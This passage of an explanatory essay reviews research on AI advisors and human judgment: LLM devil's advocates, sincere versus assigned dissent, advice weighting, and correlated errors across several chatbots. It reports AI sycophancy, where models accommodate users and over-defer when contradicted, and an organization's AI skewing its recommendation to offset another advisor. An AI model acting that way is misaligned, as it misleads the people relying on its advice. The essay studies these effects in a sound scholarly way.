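Yet people gave a malaria charity an average of £25.80 from a possible £97 lottery prize after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals don't rule out the AI having reduced donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice.

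The more either kind of advisor seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they rated it. This may have more to do with how people judge advisors who share their views than with AI.

The AI's willingness to accommodate people may explain why it had so little effect on them. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it named an amount in the conversations, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the human advisors' average of £35.90. The human advisors came from the same pool as the people they were advising, so they probably had similar ideas about a reasonable donation. The model seems to have reached a similar figure by adapting to the user, which would have removed most of the disagreement that might have changed the user's decision.

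## Assistants that argue against a choice: group decisions with a devil's advocate

An assistant that adapts to its user gives the user little disagreement to learn from. A developer could instead instruct it to argue the other side. Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the others favor. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested whether a language model could do this job. They describe their study as a first attempt, and they used GPT-3.5, an old model.

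### A language model as devil's advocate

In the experiment, 350 people recruited online worked in 120 groups, which started with three members each. Each group judged eight cases, predicting whether real criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. For each case, members first read the defendant's profile, including age, race and criminal history, and made their own predictions. The members then saw the prediction of an AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat, and gave final predictions. The majority's answer became the group's decision, and a correct decision earned a 40-cent bonus.

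RiskComp was a small statistical model, not a chatbot. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten prior adult crimes out of its training data. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants had no warning of this weakness, because the practice cases included no such defendants and RiskComp predicted 75% of those cases correctly.

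Some groups discussed the cases without a devil's advocate. The others had one that argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first prediction. A static version posted only three short criticisms at the start. An interactive version replied during the discussion whenever someone gave a reason for the view it opposed.

Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for right-or-wrong answers is roughly seven percentage points at most. The evidence for this gain is weak because the p-value was 0.047 and the researchers compared four versions of the advocate with the control group. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would make the result non-significant.

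It is also unclear how this advocate helped. Groups that had it did not follow significantly more of RiskComp's correct recommendations or significantly fewer of its wrong ones. None of the other versions significantly reduced overreliance either. The static advocate that argued against RiskComp may have led groups to follow RiskComp's correct recommendations more often (p = 0.062), even though it had argued against those too.

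The interactive advocate helped mainly with the kinds of cases in RiskComp's training data, not those where groups most needed a warning. Chiang and colleagues point out that they gave the language model RiskComp's prediction but no information about how they had trained RiskComp. The language model therefore could not explain why a particular prediction might be unreliable.

An advocate that objects to every recommendation can't show people which ones to doubt. RiskComp was right on about 56% of the cases, so more than half of the objections were to correct predictions. Like the randomly placed hedges in the medical study, these objections could help only by prompting people to look at the case again. Groups with the interactive advocate against RiskComp wrote about 200 more words in discussion than groups without an advocate, which fits this explanation.

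The advocates had little effect on how demanding, rushed or frustrating people found the task. But people whose groups had the most successful advocate rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did (3.82 against 4.41 on a five-point scale). Here too, people's ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The advocates also irritated some people, partly with good reason, because the model repeated itself and kept asking about facts that were not in the profiles. One participant suggested ignoring it.

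A devil's advocate that argued against the majority had no detectable effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were too weak to change people's minds, or that contradicting people directly made them less willing to talk. Discussions with the interactive advocate were indeed shorter when it opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp.

### Newer assistants in group discussions

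Later experiments have tried AI advocates in groups where some members have more power than others. A human devil's advocate risks losing the group's acceptance, a risk that matters less for a chatbot. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less isolated with an AI advocate because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle. Another junior participant thought the group might as well save its energy if the outcome would be the same either way.

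*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways an AI can help a low-status group member who disagrees with the majority. When the AI generated its own counterarguments, the discussion became broader and the atmosphere improved. When it reworded the member's messages to make them anonymous, participants often felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. These findings concern the discussion, and a more open discussion does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

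There is stronger evidence that an AI can improve a group's accuracy by facilitating its discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) reached the correct decision without a facilitator. With a language model that facilitated at the level of individual members, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and as many did with one that facilitated at the level of the group. Because the comparison was with no facilitator, it can't show whether contradicting people would add anything to other kinds of help.

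### Sincere and assigned dissent

Human devil's advocates may not believe what they argue, which is a known weakness. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real and assigned disagreement in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. The members of each three-person group either all favored the same option or were split two to one, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. A real split did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, and the researchers found that confidence was an important part of the explanation.

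Assigned dissent still reduced one-sided searching, though less than real disagreement did (Frey and Schulz-Hardt, 2001). The two may also work well together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports that groups were less inclined to persist with a losing investment when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

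Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates. Both made identical arguments, so any difference in their effects could not be due to sincere dissenters arguing better. In one experiment, participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favored a low sum, and some saw messages from a supposed group member who wanted a high one. They were led to believe either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. Those who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more points in favor of their original position.

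In the other experiment, participants discussed a management problem and then listed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everyone knew that she believed what the experimenter had asked her to argue.

These experiments measured how people thought, and neither problem had a correct answer. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites reviews showing that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, but notes that this may be because it gives the discussion more structure. Assigned dissent can therefore be useful even if it stimulates less original thought.

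An AI instructed to object resembles a person assigned to play devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but their participants knew its role, and it would have argued the other side if RiskComp's prediction had been reversed. An assistant is closer to a sincere dissenter if it assesses the question for itself and disagrees only when it reaches a different answer. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of assistant, so we don't know whether people would respond to the second kind as they do to a sincere person.

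Sincere dissent deserves to be taken more seriously partly because it shows that someone has considered the case and come to a different conclusion, whereas an assigned advocate would have objected anyway. But this can't fully explain Nemeth's results, because people also got no benefit from an advocate they knew to be sincere. The Spirituality & Health article suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because there is little point in trying to persuade them. Users might respond the same way to a chatbot if they know it has been instructed to disagree.

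### New information and a second look

Disagreement can help judges by giving them something they lack, such as a fact or the right answer, or by making them reconsider their own reasons. The 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues comes close to separating these effects.

Groups of three students chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student's sheet gave only some of this information, selected to mislead. It listed three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others. Groups could reliably identify the best candidate only by combining what their members knew. Before the discussion, the researchers asked the students which candidate they preferred and used the answers to form the groups.

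| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favored the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

When the researchers gave every member all the information, all 19 groups chose correctly.

Disagreement helped even when every member had proposed a wrong answer (p = 0.044), so the benefit must have come from a closer look at information the group already had. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

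Groups chose the best candidate much more often when one member favored that candidate. These members had no more facts than the others, so the groups did better because somebody argued for the right answer. The members who favored the best candidate had done so despite misleading information, so they may also have been better judges in general, which could explain part of the difference.

For an AI advisor, these results suggest that being right matters more than disagreeing. Three quarters of the groups whose only dissent was mistaken still chose the wrong pilot. The students could also get missing facts from one another, but someone who consults a chatbot alone has no teammates to supply them. When that person reconsiders a choice, they can draw only on what they already know or can find, and the same limit applies to hedges. Having relevant evidence of its own can help an assistant be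 right and supply facts the user lacks.

### Whether judges ignore advice that is far from their own view

A disagreeing advisor can help only if the judge takes its view seriously. Yaniv (2004) found that people gave advice less weight the further it lay from their first estimate. If they disregard distant advice, an advisor will have the least influence on people who are badly wrong and most need its help.

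But a lower weight doesn't necessarily mean less influence. If a judge gives a weight of 0.5 to advice 20 units from her initial estimate and 0.4 to advice 50 units away, she moves 10 units in the first case and 20 in the second. To disregard distant advice, she would have to move less as the distance grew.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) tested this with 157 general practitioners in the United Kingdom. The doctors read descriptions of 20 fictional patients and estimated each one's chance of having colorectal cancer. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator based on the records of millions of patients, and could revise their own. The two estimates differed by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and the doctors moved 10.2 points toward the calculator. Their mean weight of advice was 0.54, well above the average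 of 0.39 across the field.

The weight fell with distance, but the doctors kept moving further as the gap widened. By the study's fitted curve, one more point of disagreement moved them another 0.74 points when the gap was 10 points, and another 0.58 when it was 50. The curve did not turn down within the observed range of gaps. Pálfi and colleagues cite six general-knowledge experiments from 2015 with a similar result. In five of them, people's movement increased in proportion to the distance.

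Individual decisions were less encouraging than the average, because the doctors did not change their estimate at all in 29% of cases. They adopted the calculator's figure completely in 27%. They also changed their first estimate less when they were surer of it, so a confident doctor who is wrong is harder to correct. Because the calculator was probably much more accurate than the doctors, Pálfi and colleagues believe the best weight to give its figure was close to 1. The doctors had volunteered for a study about algorithms, so others might resist more. In an earlier study of 15 general practitioners, the experienced ones said they ignored the calculator when it conflicted with their own judgment.

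Advisors find it even harder to influence a choice between two options, because the judge can't move partway toward the advice. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who started with the wrong answer usually kept it even when the AI was right.

Giving less weight to distant advice can be sensible. If an advisor is usually accurate but sometimes makes large mistakes, as language models do, an estimate far from the judge's own is more likely to be one of those mistakes. But a large gap may equally mean that the judge has made one. If the advisor explains its answer, she can use the explanation to find out which of them is wrong. The doctors saw only a number, with no explanation.

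### Whether the assistant keeps a correct answer

Even a judge who is open to disagreement gains little if the assistant drops a correct answer as soon as she objects. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how language models respond to contradiction, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small and now old model from Google.

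Gemma answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. They then gave it an answer from another language model, which they had invented, along with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it or was hidden, regardless of which answer was correct. The researchers left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the trials and removed it in the other half.

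Bayes' rule gives the right response to such advice. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an advisor that is right 70% of the time contradicts it. Its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With two options, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the advisor's accuracy. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched far too readily.

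| Stated accuracy of the opposing advice | Confidence below which switching is justified | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss and should have had no effect, yet it usually changed Gemma's mind unless Gemma was at least 77% sure of its answer. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. In the example above, a change that large would lower Gemma's confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would give up an answer it should have kept. Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost exactly the right effect.

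When Gemma could see its earlier answer, it switched after 39% of contradictions, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. These rates include advice with a stated accuracy of 90% or 100%, which Gemma would usually have been right to follow, so they are not error rates. Seeing the answer also made Gemma more confident when it received no advice, although the answer gave it no new information. The effect on switching disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the displayed answer came from another model.

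An assistant in an ordinary conversation can see its earlier answers, so the lower rate is probably closer to what users experience. Even when Gemma could see its earlier answer, it gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved, after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing that answer. GPT-4o also overreacted to contradiction, but a small DeepSeek model largely ignored the advice.

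Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. But they say sycophancy can't be the full explanation, since a merely deferential model should also have given too much weight to advice that agreed with it. The opposing advice in their study was presented as coming from a model and included no argument, so a user who insists or gives reasons may have a different effect. Naveed and Fain ran tests with a simulated user of this kind, and their results suggest that telling a model to judge claims on their merits can make it hold firm more often.

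This weakness makes it harder to get sincere dissent from an assistant. Nemeth's work suggests that a dissenter has to be persistent as well as sincere, but a model that disagrees on the merits may give in when the user repeats a mistaken view. The user may then take this as confirmation. A model instructed to object will keep objecting, as GPT-3.5 did to the point of annoyance, but it will object whether or not the user is wrong.

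## Agreement taken as a sign of accuracy: choosing advisors and counting them

Taking an assistant's agreement as confirmation can be reasonable. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so people who work separately are more likely to give the same answer when they are right. Agreement is also often the only evidence people have about an advisor's accuracy. Few people find out whether their tax advice was correct, but they know whether it matched what they already thought. Similarly, someone who asks three chatbots the same question may be unable to check the answers but can see whether they match.

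Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the opinions are independent. An advisor who copies the judge always agrees with her, and three chatbots that learned the same false claim will agree with one another.

### What agreement reveals about an advisor

Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. Her advisor is right with probability b, and the two make their mistakes independently. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

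ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If someone is right 70% of the time, an advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. She can therefore tell which advisor is better without learning any correct answers. But the signal is weak, because a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. If she were guessing, both advisors would agree with her half the time and she would learn nothing. If she were usually wrong, the better advisor would agree with her less.

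She can learn more by taking her own confidence into account. On questions where she is 95% sure, and right that often, the two advisors would agree with her 77% and 59% of the time. On questions where she is 55% sure, they would agree 53% and 51% of the time. Disagreement should therefore count heavily against an advisor when she is sure of her answer and hardly at all when she isn't. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic and test whether people use it.

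In the first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone's accuracy near 70%. After each answer, participants heard from one of four virtual advisors and could revise their answer and their confidence in it. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. One advisor in each pair had high confidence sensitivity and was never wrong when it said "I'm sure". Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual answers.

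The more accurate advisors had more influence on people's answers, and so did those with high confidence sensitivity. Both effects appeared with and without feedback. However, with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from feedback. People without feedback also tended to rate the better advisors as more competent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

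### When agreement rewards an echo

The advisors in that experiment made their mistakes independently of the participants. In a second experiment, with 46 new people, Pescetelli and Yeung removed this independence by controlling how often each advisor agreed with right and wrong answers. The clearest comparison is between two of the four advisors, which both agreed with the participant on 79% of the questions the participant got right. When the participant was wrong, one agreed 83% of the time and the other only 17%. The advisor that usually agreed with wrong answers was right 60% of the time overall, and the other was right 80% of the time, even though it agreed with participants less often.

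Without feedback, people rated advisors that agreed with them more often as more competent, and their ratings did not reflect accuracy at all. Agreement also increased an advisor's influence on their answers, while accuracy had a weaker, barely significant effect. People gave more weight to advice from an advisor that often agreed with them, even when it disagreed, so they had formed an opinion of the advisor and weren't just rejecting unwelcome answers one at a time.

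Feedback made people's ratings of advisors depend much more on accuracy. But people still gave higher ratings to advisors that agreed with them more than to equally accurate ones that agreed less, and gave their advice more weight. The lack of better evidence therefore seems to explain only part of the appeal of agreement.

A third experiment tested whether people take their own confidence into account. Its three advisors were each right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When the participant was right, a "bias-sharing" advisor agreed more often if the participant was confident, an "anti-bias" advisor agreed more often if the participant was unsure, and a neutral advisor agreed equally often either way. The anti-bias advisor is the most useful, because it supports right answers that the participant might otherwise abandon.

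People with feedback rated the bias-sharing advisor lowest on average, and people without feedback rated it highest. This reversal fits the theory, but without feedback the bias-sharing advisor was rated significantly higher than only the neutral one. The theory predicts its largest lead over the anti-bias advisor, but that lead was not significant. Jaquiery's chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* reports a later laboratory study with 24 people, which found no difference in influence between the bias-sharing and anti-bias advisors. The evidence that people judge advisors by agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they adjust for their own confidence.

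Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated a population made up of two groups with opposite biases, whose members judged one another by how much they agreed. The biases soon faded when members consulted each other at random, but persisted when members preferred to consult those they trusted and rarely learned the right answers. In this model, the biases persisted because members could choose their advisors, which participants in the experiments could not do.

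### Choosing between an accurate advisor and an agreeing one

Jaquiery tested whether people choose advisors that agree with them. Participants first answered a series of questions with each of two advisors, then chose which one to hear from on each new question. Some experiments used the dots task without feedback on the advisors, and each analysis included 50 people. Others asked about the dates of historical events, with 33 to 74 people, and only some of these participants received feedback while getting to know the advisors. The table shows how often people chose the advisor named first in each pair, where 50% would mean no preference.

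| Pair of advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or inaccurate | 57% | 45% (not significant) | 67% |
| Agreeing or disagreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% (not significant) |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% (not significant) | 49% (not significant) | 81% |

People without feedback preferred the more accurate advisor in the dots task but not in the dates task, possibly because the two advisors' agreement rates in the dates task were too close for almost anyone to notice a difference. By the agreement formula, the accurate advisor in the dots task would have agreed with a typical participant about five more times than the inaccurate one over 60 questions. The dates task was harder, and participants got only 60% of the questions right on their own. The expected difference in agreement there was less than one question over the 14 they answered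 with each advisor.

When the advisors differed mainly in how often they agreed, people without feedback preferred the agreeing one in both tasks. This didn't lead to worse advice in the dots task, where both advisors were equally accurate. In the dates task, the agreeing advisor was about five points less accurate, so people tended to choose slightly worse advice.

The last and hardest test paired an accurate advisor with an agreeing one. In the dots task, the accurate advisor was right 80% of the time and agreed with people on about 63% of questions. The agreeing advisor agreed 80% of the time, whether people were right or wrong, and was right about 63% of the time. Jaquiery predicted that people without feedback would choose the agreeing advisor, but on average they had no preference. They could still tell the two apart, since about half of the participants in the dots task chose one advisor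 too consistently for chance to explain, and they were split almost evenly between the two.

People may differ in whether they want reassurance or another perspective. Another possible explanation is the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. The two advisors agreed with participants equally often when participants were right, but the accurate one disagreed more often when they were wrong. People are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so under this heuristic they would have held those extra disagreements against the advisor less.

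Having no preference between the advisors still made participants less accurate than they could have been. While they were getting to know the advisors in the dots task, the accurate one raised their accuracy by five points and the agreeing one didn't raise it at all. In the corresponding dates experiment, where participants placed events on a timeline, the accurate advisor reduced their average error by 9.7 years and the agreeing one by only 1.5. People who had received feedback chose the accurate advisor 81% of the time, although its dates were usually much further from their own. This suggests that many people will accept advice that contradicts them once they have seen that it helps.

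The figures from the dates task are less certain than those from the dots task. Only 14 people chose between the accurate and agreeing advisors without feedback. Each advisor also appeared in the same place on the screen for everyone, which could have distorted any single percentage, since people in two of the dots experiments chose the upper advisor about two thirds of the time. But position can't easily explain the gap between 49% and 81%, because the layout was the same with and without feedback.

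People who judge a chatbot's accuracy by how often it agrees with them would overrate a sycophantic one. They could also overrate a chatbot with no tendency to flatter, if they and the chatbot had picked up the same mistaken belief from similar web pages.

### Counting advisors who agree with one another

Someone who consults several advisors can also compare their answers. In simulations, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025, *How wise is the crowd*) found that when people answer independently and have no shared bias, groups whose answers are close together tend to be more accurate. Members of these groups also tend to be more competent, though this link is weaker.

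People take agreement as a sign that an answer is accurate and that those who gave it are competent. Pfänder and colleagues showed 200 participants estimates by three or ten players of an unknown game and asked them to guess the right answer. Participants rated their confidence in their guess at 4.6 out of 7 when the estimates were close together and 3.2 when they were scattered. They also thought that players who agreed were better at the game.

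Estimates can be close together for reasons other than accuracy. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, then showed them three other people's estimates and let them revise their own. According to the passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a computer chose the three estimates from a pool of 100, at random for half of the questions and from those closest to the participant's own estimate for the other half. The screen showed which method it had used.

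Advice chosen because it is close to the judge's own estimate contains almost no information about the right answer. If a judge guesses that a bowl of rice has 300 calories, a pool of 100 guesses will probably include three near 300 whether the true figure is 200 or 400. Yet seeing such estimates made people more confident, and seeing randomly drawn ones did not. When people could bet on the accuracy of their final estimates, they did so 58% of the time after the selected advice and 42% after the random advice, although their estimates were more accurate after the random advice. Yaniv and colleagues note in a 2008 conference abstract that people made this mistake even though they knew how the computer had chosen the opinions.

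The selected estimates were close to the participant's own and to one another, so either kind of agreement could have raised confidence. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt separated the two by adding a condition in which the advisors agreed with one another but not with the participant. They confirmed Yaniv and colleagues' account of why accuracy differed, but found that confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the participant's first estimate. Participants in the original experiment may therefore have gained more confidence from advice that matched their own opinion than from agreement among the advisors.

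Agreement among advisors still matters when people have no opinion of their own, as in Pfänder's game. It also seems to matter when advisors give probabilities. Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, found that agreement was among the best predictors of decision makers' confidence, along with the advisors' stated confidence and how predictable the event seemed. They explain this by "system neglect", the tendency to focus on the signals one receives and pay too little attention to the process that produced them.

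A simple case shows why that process matters. Suppose two forecasters each give a 70% chance of rain, and rain and no rain were equally likely beforehand. If both looked at the same weather map, the second forecast adds nothing and the chance is still 70%. If each had separate evidence, the two forecasts support each other, and by Bayes' rule the chance is

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84

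*To Bayes or Not to Bayes* compares two models of how people combine forecasts. One averages the forecasts, and the other applies Bayes' rule as if the advisors were independent. Neither method is right in every case, and which one to use can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

### How much shared errors cost

As Yaniv (2006), in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions*, explains, the gain in accuracy from extra opinions shrinks as the opinions become more correlated. For numerical estimates, the size of the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose n advisors are equally good, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The sum of their errors has a variance of nσ² from the individual errors, plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the overlap between them. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of their average:

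σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) of the average when each advisor's own typical error is 10.

| Number of advisors | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

If advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five advisors provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide less than two independent ones. A judge who can choose would do better to ask two advisors who think differently than twenty who think alike.

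Correlated advisors also look more reliable than they are. Errors that all the advisors share move their estimates in the same direction, so they don't add to the spread between them. When ρ is 0.6, the estimates typically have a standard deviation of about 6.3 instead of 10. A judge who assumed that five such advisors were independent would infer from this spread that their average had a typical error of about 2.8, when it is really 8.2. With five independent advisors, she would correctly infer a larger error, about 4.5, from their wider spread.

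She could avoid this mistake if she knew how the advisors had reached their answers and took that into account. Pfänder and colleagues tested whether people take this into account and found mixed results. In one experiment, participants read either that the players had answered independently or that they had first discussed the game at length. Participants were slightly more confident when they read about a discussion, averaging 4.0 out of 7 compared with 3.8. This may be sensible, because discussion often improves a group's estimates.

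Another experiment gave some participants a stronger reason to discount agreement. They read that three experts had all invested in a stock and would benefit if others believed it would reach a particular price. These participants rated predictions that were close together 0.9 points more accurate than scattered ones on a seven-point scale. When the experts had no such interest, the difference was 1.9 points. People therefore discounted the agreement by about half, although agreement among three experts with the same reason to name the same price is very little evidence that the price is right.

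### Asking several AI systems

Anyone can now ask several chatbots the same question, or ask one chatbot several times. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) analyze how the answers would look to the user. Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem concerns a vote between two options. If the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

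Sasahara and colleagues point out that a larger group is also more likely to be visibly divided. If 20 independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisors disagree with the rest in about 61%. Users who took every such split as a sign of unreliability would often reject excellent advice. With less accurate advisors, a split can be more common than a correct majority, as with 14 advisors who are each right 70% of the time, but the majority is still right in about 94% of cases.

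If the advisors are independent and equally accurate, only the margin of the vote matters. When each is right 70% of the time, every extra vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.7/0.3. An 8–6 vote therefore gives an 84.5% chance that the majority is right, the same as when two advisors agree. If five advisors all agree, the chance is 98.6%.

Shared errors can reverse this. Suppose each of five AI advisors is still right 70% of the time, but on one question in ten they all share a misconception and give the same wrong answer. On the remaining questions, they err independently and are each right about 78% of the time. The next table shows how far a user should trust the majority in each case.

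| Vote | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if the advisors share some misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 98% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 78% |

When advisors share misconceptions, a unanimous answer is barely more reliable than a single advisor's. It is also less reliable than a divided vote, because a dissenting vote shows that the question isn't one on which all five share a misconception. The advisors would also be unanimous about twice as often, on 36% of questions instead of 17%, so users would see unanimous answers more often, though these would be weaker evidence of accuracy. The figure of one question in ten is invented, but Sasahara and colleagues cite related work on a "paradox of unanimity", in which the possibility of a systematic failure makes overwhelming agreement less reassuring.

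How often real AI systems disagree is a poor guide to how strongly their errors are correlated. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of similarly accurate leading models disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that were each right 80% of the time would disagree on 32%. A lower rate might mean that the models share errors, but it might also mean that some questions are easy. If both models always got half of the questions right, and each independently got 60% of the others right, they would still average 80% but disagree on only 24%. Researchers therefore have to adjust for difficulty before they can attribute a low disagreement rate to shared errors. Sasahara and colleagues still expect some correlation, because models often share training data or ancestors. Errors should be even more correlated when one model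 is asked repeatedly, since its answers will share any misconceptions it has.

Their paper is a mathematical analysis with no participants, so it can't show how users respond when advisors agree or disagree. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured how people combine advice from two AI sources. In an online game, 69 people made forecasts for a city manager, received numerical advice and then revised their forecasts. In some rounds they saw two recommendations, one labeled as coming from their organization's AI and the other from a personal AI assistant. They gave some weight to each recommendation and about a third of the total weight to their own first forecast.

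Whether a third is too little weight for the judge's own forecast depends on how accurate the sources are and how far the two AI systems share errors. If all three forecasts were equally accurate and independent, the judge should give each a third of the weight. If the two AI systems' errors had a correlation of 0.6, she should keep about 44% of the weight on her own forecast, and if the systems always made the same error, she should keep half. She should give the AI systems more weight if they were more accurate than she was. The experiments with human advisors suggest that most people would reduce their trust too little after learning that two AI systems shared errors, but this experiment was not designed to test that.

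Liu and Sinchaisri focused more on how an advisor should respond when it expects its user to get a second opinion. If the organization's AI can predict that the personal assistant will recommend 120 when the right answer is 100, it can recommend 80 so that the two errors cancel out. A simple version of this policy reduced people's average error in the game but didn't eliminate it, partly because it didn't account for the weight they kept on their own forecasts. The same adjustment would mislead anyone who consulted only the organization's AI. It would also exaggerate the disagreement between the two sources, so a user could no longer learn anything from whether they matched.

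## Judging before seeing the advice: a comparison across ten datasets

Two opinions are most useful when neither has influenced the other. A judge who reads an advisor's answer before forming her own loses some of this benefit, however well the advisor expresses itself. One response is to change the procedure rather than the advisor, so that people judge first or never see the advice.

Berger and colleagues propose keeping the AI's advice hidden. A person and an AI system judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie by judging the case without seeing the AI's answer. Because nobody reads the AI's wording, its confidence or flattery can't sway anyone, but nobody can benefit from its expressions of doubt either. In one of the datasets, ChatGPT 3.5 answered "unsure" for 65% of the true news headlines, and the researchers had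 to count each of those answers as wrong.

### How much the tiebreaker procedure gained

The researchers reanalyzed ten datasets from earlier studies instead of running a new experiment. The datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, some made with AI advice and some without. For each case, the researchers paired each person's unaided judgment with every other person's and calculated how often the procedure would have reached the right answer. They then compared this rate with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

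| Task | Gain over AI advice (points) | 95% interval | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.6 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Rearrest of offenders | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 24 cases | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 196 cases | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| News headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
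| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The procedure did better in all ten datasets, though four of the intervals include zero. The paper's pooled estimate is 4.45 points, but more than 60% of the cases came from the rearrest study, which had one of the largest gains. The simple average of the ten gains is 3.4 points.

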